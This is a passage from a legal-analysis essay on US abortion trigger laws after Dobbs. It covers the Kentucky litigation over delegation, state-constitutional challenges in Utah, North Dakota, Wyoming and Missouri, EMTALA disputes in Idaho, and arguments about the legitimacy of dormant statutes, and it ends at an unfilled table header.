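That left the four claims about the trigger, and the court dismissed the two about the start date as moot. The providers had said they could not tell whether the ban began on 24 June or on 19 July, and by February 2023 both dates had passed. (Lambert took the second date from a Supreme Court rule for cases that come from state courts. *Dobbs* came from a federal court, and its judgment issued on 26 July, but that date had passed as well.)

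The delegation and Section 60 claims survived, because a win on either could bring down the ban. But Lambert added that the ban would fall only if the court could not sever the offending clause, meaning cut it out and leave the rest of the statute in force. That clause was the one that delayed the ban. Severing it would have left Kentucky with an unconditional ban, which the federal Constitution no longer prevented the state from enforcing after *Dobbs*. The providers could therefore have won on either claim and still been unable to perform abortions.

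To avoid that outcome, they would have had to show that the legislature would not have passed the ban without the trigger. They could have pointed out that a federal judge would have blocked an unconditional ban immediately in 2019. The state could have answered that the legislature passed its heartbeat law the same year without waiting for *Roe* to fall, and that a federal judge did block it. The prospect of losing in court had evidently not deterred the legislators.

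The injunction failed on a different point. A party seeking one must show that it will suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. Perry had found such harm to the patients, who might pass the legal limit for an abortion or have to give birth while the case was pending. The providers could not rely on that harm once they had lost the right to speak for their patients. Their own harm was lost business, which Kentucky courts do not treat as irreparable. Perry had also failed to start from the presumption that the statutes were valid. The court therefore held that he had abused his discretion, and it did not have to decide whether he was right about delegation.

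The challenge had a practical weakness, because the providers held the claims about the trigger while the urgent harm fell on people who were not in the case. A patient suing alongside the providers might have been able to show that harm, and Justice Bisig suggested adding one in a separate opinion.

The court sent the two surviving claims back to Perry, and he never ruled on them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *EMW Women's Surgical Center v. Cameron*, the plaintiffs moved to dismiss the case on 20 June 2023, and Perry dismissed it by agreed order a week later. The ban stayed in force, but the dismissal was without prejudice, so somebody could raise the same claims again.

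### The one justice who answered

Justices Bisig and Keller would have reinstated the injunction, but they said only that the delegation claim raised "valid questions". Justice Thompson did not discuss the claim. Justice Nickell discussed it for about three pages, although he thought the providers had no standing and the court should dismiss the whole case.

Nickell wrote that the trigger ban "appears to be a variety of contingent legislation". He drew on *Hampton* for the point that a legislature may leave a law's timing to somebody else if it can't say exactly when the law should start because that depends on future conditions. He also cited *State v. Storey*, a 1909 Washington Supreme Court decision allowing a legislature to set an indefinite start date that depends on some event. In his view, Kentucky's legislature had done no more than that, since it had written the prohibition, the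 penalties and the exceptions in 2019 and left open only the date.

He distinguished the precedents Perry had relied on. In *Dawson*, the legislature had adopted standards that did not yet exist. The trigger ban did not adopt federal law as Kentucky's law, and it did not let another body set the state's abortion policy.

This is persuasive for what happened in 2022, but it overlooks the wording of Kentucky's ban, which was to take effect "to the extent permitted" by the triggering decision. If that decision had allowed only fifteen-week bans, Kentucky's total ban might have shrunk to match. The substance of the law would then have depended on a later federal decision, much as in *Dawson*. The state could correctly reply that every criminal law applies only as far as the Constitution allows, whether or not it says so. But courts normally apply that limit to a law whose scope the legislature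 has set itself, and here the legislature would have invited the court to set the scope. *Dobbs* avoided the problem by allowing the whole ban under the federal Constitution.

Nickell's treatment of Section 60 is weaker. He mentions it alongside the other three sections and applies the general law of delegation to all four, without discussing the word "approval". The passage he quotes from *Hampton*, a federal case, can't settle what this state clause means. In that passage, the Court approves of state laws that take effect when the voters of a district accept them, which Section 60 was written to forbid outside its listed subjects.

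His conclusion about Section 60 may still be right, for the simpler reason that overruling *Roe* did not approve anything Kentucky had enacted, but no Kentucky court has said so.

### Could *Dobbs* bring a statute to life?

Aceves makes a broader objection than the Kentucky providers did, arguing that trigger laws were never laws. In his view, *Roe* and *Casey* voided every state law that contradicted them, so a ban passed while they stood was void from the beginning, and *Dobbs* could not activate it. Prosecuting a doctor under such a ban would therefore punish conduct that no valid law had made a crime. A state that wanted to ban abortion after *Dobbs* would have to pass a new statute.

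There is some authority for his starting point. Bisig quotes a Kentucky decision from 1951, *Harrod v. Whaley*, to the effect that an unconstitutional statute "is no law at all". (Nickell objects that the case was about a prisoner challenging a final conviction, and has little to do with blocking a statute in advance.)

But the argument fits pre-*Roe* bans much better than trigger laws. A pre-*Roe* ban still purported to bind doctors while *Roe* forbade such bans, whereas a trigger law prohibited nothing during those years. It provided that abortion would become a crime if the Constitution came to permit the ban, and it is hard to see how that contradicted *Roe*.

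*The Brig Aurora* also counts against Aceves, because in that case Congress revived an act that had already expired. He could answer that Congress had power over foreign trade the whole time, while Kentucky in 2019 had no power to ban abortion before viability. *Druggan v. Anderson* (1925) is closer to the trigger laws. In that case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that it "would be going far" to say that Congress could not have passed a Prohibition law conditional on the Eighteenth Amendment's ratification. Congress would then have been legislating before it had the power, on condition that the power arrived. The remark was about Congress and was not necessary to the decision, but the abortion trigger laws had the same structure.

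Aceves also objects that trigger laws violate the separation of powers because they leave the Supreme Court to decide whether and when they apply. Wallace-Wolf replies that the Court is only doing its ordinary judicial work. He has no stake in defending trigger laws, since he thinks they offend the rule of law for a different reason.

His argument is the stronger one. The justices in *Dobbs* had to rule on Mississippi's fifteen-week law, and they would have faced the same question if no state had ever passed a trigger law. They did not have to consider whether abortion should be a crime in Idaho or Tennessee, which the legislatures there had already decided. The justices could foresee that overruling *Roe* would bring a number of bans into effect, but foreseeing a consequence that someone else has attached to a decision is different from choosing it. The French government came closer to triggering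 the American trade law deliberately, since it acted partly because of that law, but even that did not make it a legislator.

### When the condition is a prediction

Wallace-Wolf's reply does not easily apply to an official who certifies. A judge who overrules a precedent is resolving a dispute after hearing arguments from both sides. Mississippi's attorney general had no dispute to resolve and heard no opposing argument when she found it "reasonably probable" that the Supreme Court would uphold the state's ban. Her finding was also a prediction. If she had found survival improbable, the ban would have stayed dormant, even though *Roe* was gone. Aceves's complaint that somebody outside the legislature decides whether and when the law applies is much stronger against this kind of clause than against one that waits only for a ruling.

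A delegation challenge would probably still fail under the federal cases. "Reasonably probable" is no vaguer than "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", which the Supreme Court upheld in *Field*. The attorney general had to answer one legal question, not decide whether a ban was desirable, and the legislature had already written what would happen if the answer was yes. A court applying *Hampton* would very likely find an intelligible principle there. Kentucky's stricter test, which lets the legislature delegate only administrative decisions, is less certain to allow this delegation, but a legal forecast is at least not a policy decision on its face.

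Because a forecast is so hard to disprove, the wording restrains only an official who forecasts honestly. A dishonest official would in practice be making the choice, even though the legislature had supplied a standard. This is a reason to doubt the clause's drafting, even if the clause is constitutional.

Wyoming's clause has a more basic defect. Its governor "may, if applicable, certify" after a favourable report from the attorney general. If "may" gives him a free choice, the act sets no standard for making it, and the ban becomes law only if he wants it to. In *Field*, by contrast, the Court stressed that the president had a duty to act once he had made his finding. A judge could save the clause by reading "may" as "must", since courts prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional. But that would take away a discretion that the legislature, judging by the bill's history, gave the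 governor deliberately.

Under a clause like Section 60, much would depend on which of these jobs the certifier had. An official who confirms that the Court has overruled *Roe* isn't approving anything, and may oppose both the ruling and the ban. An official who predicts that the ban will survive is at least vouching for its legality. A governor's optional certification seems to be approval. The Kentucky providers named the state's attorney general as an approving authority, though the ban gave him no role. The same claim would have been serious against a statute like Wyoming's.

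## What stopped some of the bans after they were activated?

Challenges to the trigger mechanism never stopped a ban for more than about a month, but challenges to what the bans prohibited were much more successful because *Dobbs* had removed only the federal right to abortion. A state law must also comply with the state's own constitution, which may protect more than the federal one does, and the state's supreme court has final authority to interpret that constitution. Federal statutes, including one on emergency hospital care, also override conflicting state laws. In some states, voters can amend the state constitution themselves.

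By late 2026, state constitutions had stopped four of the thirteen trigger laws. The trigger conditions were almost entirely about the federal right to abortion, so an official could correctly find the condition met even where the ban was about to fail under the state constitution.

### Three days in Utah

Planned Parenthood's Utah affiliate sued on 25 June 2022, the day after the legislature's lawyer certified the ban by email, and a judge blocked the ban on 27 June. According to the League of Women Voters, whose Utah branch later filed a brief supporting the challenge, the lawsuit relied on many rights under the state constitution, including bodily autonomy and freedom of conscience. On 19 July the court extended the block with a preliminary injunction.

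The state appealed, but on 1 August 2024 the Utah Supreme Court left the injunction in place in *Planned Parenthood Association v. State*. The court did not hold that the ban was unconstitutional. According to UCLA Law's summary, *Planned Parenthood Association of Utah v. State*, the justices found "serious questions" about whether the ban violated the state's guarantee of equal rights and its unwritten rights to bodily integrity and to make family decisions. That was enough to keep the ban on hold but would not be enough to strike it down.

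Utah's justices also accepted that Planned Parenthood would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Kentucky's supreme court had rejected the same claim from Kentucky providers the year before. This disagreement about what counts as harm to a clinic is one reason Kentucky's ban was in effect during its lawsuit and Utah's was not.

No Utah court has issued a final ruling on the ban since. Fox 13's *Utah asks judge to remove block on Utah's near-total abortion ban* reported that both sides had asked the trial judge to decide the case without a trial, and that he had scheduled arguments for April 2026. Then the legislature created a new kind of court, with three randomly chosen judges, and let the state ask to move constitutional cases there. *A panel of judges made to hear Utah constitutional lawsuits* (McKellar, 2026) lists the abortion case among three prominent lawsuits that the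 state tried to move. Planned Parenthood objected that the legislature had no power to create such a court or let the state move cases to it. The Utah Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026, and KSL's *Utah Supreme Court weighs 'constitutional panel' lawmakers created to hear some cases* noted that the ban was still on hold. A preliminary order has blocked the ban for more than four years, and abortion remains legal in Utah up to 18 weeks.

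### One vote short in North Dakota

North Dakota's trigger law never took effect. After the dispute over the early certification, Judge Romanick blocked the law again on 25 August 2022, this time because of the state constitution.

The North Dakota Supreme Court upheld the injunction against the state's trigger law on 16 March 2023. It held that the state constitution's rights to defend life and to obtain safety include a right to an abortion that preserves a woman's life or health. The trigger law fell well short of protecting that right. It made every abortion a crime and left the doctor to prove at trial that the patient would otherwise have died, or that the pregnancy resulted from rape or incest. It had no defence for abortions that protected a patient's health.

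The legislature replaced the law the next month. The new ban turned the defences into exceptions, so a doctor who met one had not committed a crime. It also added an exception for serious threats to health, but limited the exceptions for rape and incest to the first six weeks. Because *Dobbs* had already removed the federal obstacle, the replacement had no trigger.

Romanick struck down the replacement ban in September 2024, and in January 2025 the state supreme court refused to reinstate it during the appeal. In November 2025, three of the court's five justices agreed with him that the ban was unconstitutionally vague. But North Dakota's constitution requires four justices to strike down a statute, so the ban took effect again.

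### Wyoming's health-care amendment

A 2012 amendment to Wyoming's constitution, which gives competent adults the right to make their own health-care decisions, defeated the state's bans. The amendment was a response to the Affordable Care Act and had nothing to do with abortion when voters approved it. The trigger law took effect on 27 July 2022, and Judge Melissa Owens blocked it the same day.

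In March 2023 the legislature replaced the trigger law with a new ban and passed a separate ban on abortion pills. Owens also blocked these laws and struck them down in 2024. Utah Public Radio's *The Wyoming Supreme Court voted to protect abortion access* (2026) reported that the Wyoming Supreme Court agreed with her on 6 January 2026, by four votes to one. The ruling concerned the two 2023 laws, so no court issued a final judgment on the trigger law.

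Wyoming argued that abortion is not health care and lost on that point, although the justices recognised that the 2012 amendment was not written with abortion in mind. According to The Independent's *Abortion stays legal in Wyoming as its top court strikes down laws*, they said it was not their job to "add words" to the constitution, but that legislators could ask voters for an amendment that dealt with abortion more clearly. The state then had to show that the bans protected unborn life without unduly restricting the woman's right, and most of the justices thought it had not.

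The amendment was almost ten years old when the legislature passed the trigger law, so someone could have found the problem by then. But the act did not require anyone to look for it, and the attorney general's report to the governor covered only *Dobbs*.

Wyoming's legislators have since passed another ban, which covers most abortions after a fetal heartbeat can be detected. Governor Gordon signed it on 9 March 2026 but called it a "likely fragile legal effort", according to Fox News' *Wyoming court blocks fetal heartbeat abortion law* (2026). It took effect that month, and a judge blocked it in April on the basis of the same 2012 amendment. WTOP's *Wyoming judge blocks law that bans all but earliest abortions* (2026) reported that Gordon was still asking legislators to put a constitutional amendment to the voters. Lesser restrictions are also in dispute. *Wyoming AG asks high court to rebuff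 ruling on 3 abortion laws* (Wolfson, 2026) describes an appeal from late November over mandatory ultrasounds and other rules that a judge had struck down.

### Courts that found a smaller right, or none

On 21 March 2023, in *Oklahoma Call for Reproductive Justice v. Drummond*, the Oklahoma Supreme Court recognised a much narrower right than the one in Wyoming. By five votes to four, it held that the state constitution protects an abortion when a doctor determines, to a reasonable degree of medical certainty or probability, that continuing the pregnancy will endanger the woman's life. The danger does not have to be immediate. The court struck down a 2022 law that allowed life-saving abortions only in a medical emergency, but left in force the 1910 ban that the trigger law was meant to revive, because that ban already had an exception for preserving the woman's life. Almost all other abortions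 remained illegal.

On 5 January 2023 Idaho's supreme court upheld the state's trigger law by three votes to two, finding no right to abortion in the state constitution. The majority looked at what Idahoans would have understood their constitution to protect when they adopted it, and abortion had been a crime in the territory before then. This is close to the historical test that the US Supreme Court used in *Dobbs*. State courts that blocked bans put more weight on general rights in their constitutions, such as North Dakota's right to obtain safety.

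Mississippi's ban survived even though it seemed to face a worse problem than Idaho's. In 1998 the Mississippi Supreme Court had held that the state constitution protects a right to abortion, and the clinic from *Dobbs* relied on that precedent to challenge the trigger law. On 5 July 2022 a trial judge refused to block the law, reasoning that the precedent depended on *Roe* and that the state's justices would probably no longer follow it. The clinic closed the next day and later dropped its case. The attorney general had not mentioned the 1998 decision in the certification.

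Tennessee and Louisiana had dealt with the state-constitutional problem in advance. Tennessee voters approved an amendment in 2014 stating that nothing in the state constitution secures a right to abortion, and Louisiana voters approved a similar one in 2020. These amendments had no practical effect on abortion bans while *Roe* stood, but after *Dobbs* they blocked the state-constitutional argument that succeeded in Utah, North Dakota and Wyoming. Challengers could still argue that a ban was vague, as Louisiana's clinics did, but a legislature can answer that argument by rewriting the ban more clearly.

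### Emergency care in Idaho

The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) requires hospitals that take federal Medicare money to give stabilising treatment in an emergency. Idaho's ban allowed an abortion for medical reasons only to prevent the woman's death. Some pregnancy complications threaten an organ or future fertility well before they threaten the woman's life. The Justice Department sued Idaho in August 2022, arguing that doctors could not obey both laws in such cases.

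On 24 August 2022, the day before Idaho's ban began, US District Judge B. Lynn Winmill stopped the state from enforcing it where EMTALA, the federal emergency-care law, required an abortion. The US Supreme Court suspended his order in January 2024. That June it dismissed the case as one it should not have taken up yet, which put the order back into effect without settling whether EMTALA overrode the ban.

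The Trump administration dropped the lawsuit in March 2025. St. Luke's, a large Idaho hospital system, had already brought its own case, and Winmill granted similar protection, but only to St. Luke's staff. As a result, whether a doctor could treat the same emergency without fear of prosecution depended on which hospital the patient reached.

Texas won a similar dispute in January 2024, when a federal appeals court ruled that the federal government could not use EMTALA to require abortions that Texas law prohibited. EMTALA dates from 1986, so the possible conflict existed long before either state passed its trigger law. But how far EMTALA limited a ban depended on which court heard the case and whether the president's lawyers wanted to pursue it.

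### Did *Dobbs* leave part of the federal right in place?

A second Idaho case raises the possibility that *Dobbs* did not remove the whole federal obstacle either. Blanchard reports in *Boise doctor's abortion case reached trial this week* that Stacy Seyb, a St. Luke's specialist in high-risk pregnancies, sued in May 2024. He argued that the US Constitution still protects an abortion needed to preserve a woman's health.

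Winmill ruled for him on 13 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *Federal Court Holds Idaho's Near-Total Abortion Ban Unconstitutional for Lack of Health* (2026), he reasoned that *Dobbs* was about elective abortions and had not decided what happens when a pregnancy threatens "serious and lasting harm". He then applied a historical test like the one used in *Dobbs*. In 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, many state abortion laws had exceptions for the mother's health, and judges of the period often read them broadly. He also held that Idaho could not exclude women whose lives were at risk from self-harm. It was the first ruling by a federal trial court since *Dobbs* to find a right of this kind in the US Constitution.

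The ruling was in effect only briefly. On 25 August Winmill narrowed it to protect only Seyb, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then suspended it temporarily, according to KIVI's *Appeals court affirms stay in Idaho abortion lawsuit pending appeal*. On 30 October a panel voted two to one to suspend it for the rest of the appeal. Boise State Public Radio's *9th Circuit lifts halt on portion of Idaho's abortion ban* (2026) quotes Judge Consuelo Callahan, who thought it "unlikely" that Winmill's view of history could be reconciled with *Dobbs*. Judge Marsha Berzon dissented, calling it "an open question" how much of the older protection for health survived. Written arguments in the appeal will continue into February 2027.

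Callahan is probably right about how the case will end, because *Dobbs* applied rational-basis review to abortion laws in general, and nothing in the opinion suggests a separate rule for health. But Berzon has a point about what the Court decided. Mississippi's fifteen-week law had an exception for medical emergencies, so the justices did not have to consider a ban with no health exception.

If Seyb eventually wins, states will have to allow abortions when a pregnancy seriously threatens the patient's health. Part of Mississippi's ban will then fall, although the state's attorney general forecast in 2022 that the whole ban would survive.

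### Missouri's voters end a ban

Missouri's ban lasted about two and a half years before voters changed the state constitution. The amendment they approved on 5 November 2024, with 51.6% of the vote, protects abortion until viability. The New Republic's *Missouri Pulls Off a Massive Win on Abortion Rights* quotes the amendment's rule that any restriction "shall be presumed invalid". The state can overcome that presumption only by showing a compelling interest, and only the health of the person seeking care counts as one. A total ban meant to protect the fetus could hardly pass that test.

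But the amendment did not repeal the ban. The Southeast Missourian's *Missouri voters enshrine abortion rights* noted that someone would still have to sue. Planned Parenthood sued, and Judge Jerri Zhang blocked the ban in December 2024. Clinics still could not open because she left some of the state's licensing rules in force until February. In May 2025 the Missouri Supreme Court ordered her to withdraw her injunctions because she had applied the wrong legal test, and she issued new ones in July.

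Clinic employees described the effect as "whiplash", according to KBIA's *Missouri abortion restrictions go on trial as high-profile proceedings begin* (2026). Provisional state figures at the time of the report showed fewer than 200 abortions. The vote had removed the ban's legal basis but left many older clinic rules in place, much as *Dobbs* had removed one obstacle to the bans and left others. KSHB's *Missourians reject Amendment 3 in Nov. 3 election* (2026) reports that, after a ten-day trial in January 2026, a final ruling in June restored access to abortion pills.

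Missouri legislators argued that voters had not understood the 2024 amendment, and put a repeal on the ballot for 3 November 2026. The measure would have banned most abortions, with exceptions that included rape and incest in the first twelve weeks, and added a ban on transgender treatments for minors to the constitution. Voters rejected it by about 55% to 45%, a wider margin than in 2024, according to KCUR's *Missouri's support for abortion rights only grew since last vote* (2026). Even if it had passed, it would not have restored the trigger law as written, because the 2019 ban had no exception for rape or incest (KBIA, *Missourians reject Amendment 3, keeping abortion legal in the state*, 2026).

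Missouri's attorney general predicted in 2022 that the ban would survive, but he could not have known that voters would amend the state constitution two years later.

Voters elsewhere kept their bans. On the same day in 2026, Idaho rejected Proposition 1, which would have allowed abortion until viability and in medical emergencies after that. *Idaho voters reject abortion rights measure* (Guido, 2026) reports that about 56% voted against it in an early count. Guido also lists South Dakota among the states where measures to restore access had already failed. In Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Texas, citizens cannot put a measure on the ballot by petition, so a vote there would need the cooperation of the legislature that passed the ban.

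### The thirteen laws in late 2026

Most of the states with trigger laws still have abortion bans. Utah Public Radio's *Abortion measure in Idaho defeated as Nevada tally drags on* (2026) gives the Guttmacher Institute's count of thirteen states with total or near-total bans. Ten of these are among the thirteen states that had trigger laws, including North Dakota, whose ban is now a different law. The other three, Alabama, Indiana and West Virginia, had no trigger laws. Missouri, Utah and Wyoming had trigger laws but are not on Guttmacher's list.

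The table counts days from the *Dobbs* opinion on 24 June 2022 until each ban first became enforceable. The third column covers only court orders against a whole ban, not orders about particular doctors or emergencies.

| State | Days to first enforcement | When courts blocked the ban | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 0 | Never | In force |
| Louisiana | 0 | Twice between 27 June and about 1 August 2022 | In force, with amendments |
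| Mississippi | 13 | Never | In force |
| North Dakota | Never enforceable | From July 2022 until its replacement in April 2023 | Gone; a replacement ban is in force |
| Arkansas | 0 | Never | In force |
| Kentucky | 0 | 30 June to 1 August 2022 | In force, with amendments |
| Missouri | 0 | Since December 2024, with a gap in mid-2025 | Unenforceable; abortion is legal until viability |
| Tennessee | 62 | Never | In force, with amendments |
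| Idaho | 62 | Never | In force, with amendments |
| Utah | 0 | Since 27 June 2022 | On hold; abortion is legal up to 18 weeks |
| Oklahoma | 0 | Never | In force, subject to the right recognised in 2023 |
| Texas | 62 | Never | In force, with amendments |
| Wyoming | 33 | From 27 July 2022 until its replacement in March 2023 | Gone; the state supreme court struck down the replacement |

Nine of the thirteen laws are still in force, but at most three, in Arkansas, Mississippi and South Dakota, still apply as they did when they first took effect. Legislatures have amended the bans in Idaho, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Texas, mostly to change or clarify the medical exceptions, and the state supreme court's ruling limits Oklahoma's.

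All four of the laws that are no longer in force required an official's certification, while all six that did not require one are still in force. This is probably a coincidence, although if certification made no difference, all four failures would fall among the seven certification states only about one time in twenty. The lasting court orders in Utah, North Dakota and Wyoming concerned the right to abortion under each state's constitution, and a popular vote ended Missouri's ban. An automatic ban with the same content would have met the same obstacles in any of these states.

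## Does a law passed years earlier still express the legislature's decision?

When the Supreme Court decided *Dobbs*, the trigger laws of South Dakota, Louisiana, Mississippi and North Dakota were between fifteen and seventeen years old. The other nine were about three years old at most, and Wyoming's was only three months old. An objection based on age therefore mainly concerns four of the thirteen laws.

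### Does consent wear out?

Legislators who passed a trigger law in 2005 represented the voters of that year. Aceves thinks this is the most serious flaw in trigger laws, because their electoral legitimacy weakens as the time between the vote and the law's activation grows. Intervening events may leave no meaningful connection between the two. He also sees trigger laws as a weak form of entrenchment, in which a legislature tries to bind its successors.

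Heidi Alexander had made a similar argument in the 2008–09 volume of the *Rutgers Law Review* and proposed that courts act on it. She relied on desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through long disuse. As Wallace-Wolf quotes her, courts could invalidate trigger laws by showing that the laws, without continued use, "fail to maintain their democratic legitimacy".

Desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through long disuse, is a poor fit for trigger laws. Few American courts accept it. West Virginia's courts do, but they look for a long period in which people openly broke the law and officials let them, in effect abandoning it. Nobody could break South Dakota's ban before 2022 because *Roe* was still in force, so prosecutors had no violations to ignore. The seventeen years without a prosecution are therefore not evidence that officials had abandoned the ban.

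Aceves's argument about consent does not depend on disuse, and Wallace-Wolf answers it in three ways. First, a law that legislators phase in over several years, or that applies only in a war or an emergency, may also take effect after it has lost support, so the problem isn't peculiar to trigger laws. Second, a sitting legislature can repeal a dormant law it dislikes, and third, support for the law may have grown since it passed.

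South Dakota is the best place to test this. Its voters rejected an immediate abortion ban in 2006 and another in 2008, although the 2008 version had exceptions for rape, incest and the woman's health that the trigger law lacks. In 2009, those votes were good evidence that the trigger law had lost the public's consent. But in 2024, after two years under the ban, about 59% of voters rejected an amendment that would have protected abortion rights. None of these votes was on the trigger law itself, and some abortion-rights groups declined to back the 2024 amendment. Still, the results don't seem to show consent declining over time.

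Missouri's law, by contrast, passed only three years before it took effect, and voters overrode it just over two years later, so a law's age is a poor guide to whether it still has public support.

The Louisiana legislators in office when the state's trigger law took effect had just voted for the rewritten ban of June 2022, so Louisiana is a weaker example for the objection than it first appears. Truthout's *Overturning "Roe" Would Immediately Activate Abortion Penalties in 13 States* (2022), an opinion piece from that May, treats the state as the extreme case because a law that nobody could enforce for sixteen years would suddenly bind its current voters.

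### Illinois takes its clause back

Wallace-Wolf's least convincing reply is that the legislature could repeal the law. Repeal needs a majority in both chambers and usually the governor's signature, so one chamber or a governor can keep a dormant law in place for years after it has lost the majority that passed it. Wallace-Wolf concedes part of this, accepting that legislators may misjudge public support or be unable to act on it. Truthout adds that when other fights are more urgent, opponents have little reason to spend money and effort on a law that may never apply.

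Illinois did repeal its trigger clause, but only after 42 years. The clause, which Capitol Fax (2016) reprints, was part of the preamble to a 1975 abortion law. It provided that if the Supreme Court's abortion decisions were ever "reversed or modified", the state's former policy of prohibiting abortion except to save the mother's life "shall be reinstated".

Lawyers doubted that the Illinois clause would do anything. In 1991 Paul Linton, counsel for an anti-abortion group, told the *Chicago Tribune* that abortion would stay legal because no Illinois statute made it a crime in general. The next year *Casey* modified *Roe*, which met the clause's condition if read literally, but abortion remained legal in Illinois.

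State representative Sara Feigenholtz sponsored the repeal because of the 2016 election. Donald Trump had promised to appoint justices who would overturn *Roe*, and his victory was "quite the clarion call", she said in WBEZ's *Legislators Push To Repeal State Law That Would Outlaw Abortion In Illinois*. Her opponents denied that there was a trigger to repeal. In a statement reprinted in Miller's *Clear as mud* (2017), Chris Iverson of the Pro-Life Action League said the bill's supporters had taken an old, general statement of intent and falsely called it a trigger law. He saw this as political cover for the bill's other purpose, letting public money pay for abortions.

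Some supporters of the repeal were also unsure that the clause had any force. Lorie Chaiten of the ACLU of Illinois told Chicagoist (2017) that there was "way too much risk" in leaving anything in the state's laws that created doubt. Governor Bruce Rauner, a Republican, signed the repeal on 28 September 2017, according to Hanahan's *An Overview of Illinois Public Act 100-0538 Compliance with the Hyde Amendment*. The note on it in Harvard Law Review's *Recent Legislation* series is titled "Illinois Repeals Anti-Abortion Trigger Law", although the lawyers had been less certain about the clause. The Hospitalist reported that the state repealed the rest of the 1975 law in 2019.

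Illinois legislators repealed the clause nearly five years before *Dobbs*, but they were partly lucky in the timing. Four justices were ready to overrule *Roe* in *Casey* in 1992. With a fifth vote, the Court would have overruled it while the Illinois clause was still in place, and a court would have had to decide whether the clause had any legal effect. None of the thirteen states followed Illinois in repealing. In most of them, the most likely reason is that the majority still wanted the ban.

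### Arizona and Wisconsin

Arizona and Wisconsin had no trigger laws, but each still had a nineteenth-century abortion ban, with no clause to settle whether it would apply again if *Roe* were overturned.

Arizona's abortion ban dated from 1864, before Arizona was a state, and a court had blocked it in 1973. In March 2022 the legislature passed a fifteen-week limit and said it was not repealing the older ban, but did not settle which law would govern if *Roe* was overturned. A trial judge revived the old ban that September, and an appeals court suspended her order two weeks later. On 9 April 2024 the Arizona Supreme Court ruled four to two that the state could enforce the 1864 ban.

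Republicans controlled both chambers, but a few joined the Democrats to repeal the ban, by 32 votes to 28 in the House and 16 to 14 in the Senate. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the repeal on 2 May, 23 days after the ruling. Court delays kept the ban from taking effect before the repeal did. Voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution that November.

In Wisconsin, the courts settled whether an abortion ban from 1849 still applied. Clinics stopped providing abortions after *Dobbs* because of the ban, and for nearly fifteen months most people in the state could not get one there. Some of the clinics started again in September 2023, after a trial judge concluded that the statute did not cover consensual abortions. On 2 July 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the legislature had repealed the ban by implication, because it had since regulated abortion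 in such detail. In the three years between *Dobbs* and that ruling, legislators had neither repealed the old ban nor passed a new one.

Treanor and Sperling (1993) explained why such laws are suspect. Once a court blocks a statute, legislators have little reason to repeal it, so it may stay on the books long after they would otherwise have removed it. They proposed, in Aceves's summary, that a court should enforce a revived statute that restricts individual liberty only if a current majority supports it. Dorf on Law's *The "Revival" Alternative to Test Legislation Like the New Arkansas Abortion Ban* (2021) traces their argument to a broader version of desuetude associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

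Arizona fits the theory well, since its legislature repealed the old ban as soon as the ban was about to become enforceable. The theory applies less well to trigger laws. Kentucky's legislators knew in 2019 that *Roe* was in force, and they voted on what should happen if it were overturned. Even South Dakota's 2005 vote is better evidence of what a legislature wanted after *Roe* than a vote from 1849 or 1864. The trigger clauses also saved time. Arizona waited more than 21 months for its highest court to decide whether the old ban applied, and Wisconsin waited three years.

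### Reasons that did not exist yet

Wallace-Wolf has a different objection, which applies as much to Wyoming's three-month-old law as to South Dakota's. He argues that the rule of law requires clear rules, and also requires the institutions that make and apply law to give their sincere reasons and respond to one another's, so that citizens can follow the argument. He calls this the articulation principle, and thinks a legislature that passes a trigger law violates it in two ways.

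One failure is that the legislators don't speak up when they should. They think a ban would be right, but put it forward only on the condition that the Court comes to allow it. Wallace-Wolf compares them to someone in a discussion who withholds an opinion until everyone else shares it.

Wallace-Wolf also thinks that legislators who pass a trigger law fail to listen to the Court. They write the ban before the Court has explained why states may have one, so they cannot take the explanation into account. Wallace-Wolf sees the same defect when a lower court correctly predicts that the Supreme Court will overrule a precedent and decides a case as if that had already happened. The outcome may be right, but the judges cannot have considered reasons that nobody had given yet.

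He gives two examples of what legislators could miss. The Court might have overruled *Roe* solely because women could now take a full part in politics, which would cast doubt on any trigger law passed before they could. Or it might have acknowledged that people had come to rely on *Roe*, and asked legislatures to respond through their policies on adoption and public health. He accepts that *Dobbs* was nothing like either example, and that many states would have ignored such a request anyway. He argues that legislators should at least wait to hear what the Court says, but he does not claim that a trigger law is void if they don't.

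The complaint that these legislatures did not speak up is hard to reconcile with what they did. South Dakota's legislature passed immediate bans in 2004 and 2006, and Mississippi's passed the fifteen-week law that led to *Dobbs*. Both put their views to the courts openly and also kept a dormant ban. Aceves, by contrast, thinks legislators seem to break their oath to uphold the Constitution when they knowingly pass a law that contradicts it as the Court then reads it. A legislature that followed Wallace-Wolf's advice and passed its ban outright would be more exposed to that criticism.

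The complaint about not listening is stronger, and the amendments that followed *Dobbs* can help test it. At least six of the thirteen legislatures amended or replaced their bans by 2025, so a trigger law does not stop a legislature from reconsidering, but it does so after the ban has taken effect. Idaho, Tennessee and Texas had 62 days between the opinion and the start of their bans, and none of their legislatures revised the text in that time.

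When legislatures did act, they were mostly responding to doctors who did not know when they could treat a patient, and in North Dakota to a ruling by the state's supreme court. They were not responding to the reasoning in *Dobbs*, which gave them little to respond to because the majority left the content of abortion law to elected representatives. Legislators got the information they had lacked from seeing the bans in force, and could not have got it by waiting to read the opinion.

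Wallace-Wolf's objection would be more serious where the triggering event shows what the rule should contain. If a safety test found a danger in one method of training AI systems, a legislature might want to halt only that method. A dormant statute passed years earlier could make that distinction only if its drafters had anticipated it.

### Exceptions that nobody had used

Until June 2022 no doctor had treated a patient under any of the thirteen bans, and no judge had interpreted their exceptions. Wallace-Wolf points out that an old statute in regular use can stay up to date because judges, officials and legislators keep arguing over what it means. A dormant statute gets no such attention, so mistakes in its text can remain until somebody has to rely on it.

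Tennessee's 2019 ban was among the worst drafted because it had no exceptions. A doctor who ended a pregnancy to save a woman's life could be charged with a felony, and then had to prove at trial that the abortion was necessary. The text did not exclude ectopic pregnancies, in which the embryo implants outside the womb and almost never survives. Legislators fixed both problems in April 2023, eight months after the ban took effect. Richard Briggs, a heart surgeon and Republican state senator who had supported the 2019 law, was among those who pushed for the change.

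The table shows how five states later changed the medical parts of their bans.

| State | Medical provision when *Roe* fell | Main later changes |
|---|---|---|
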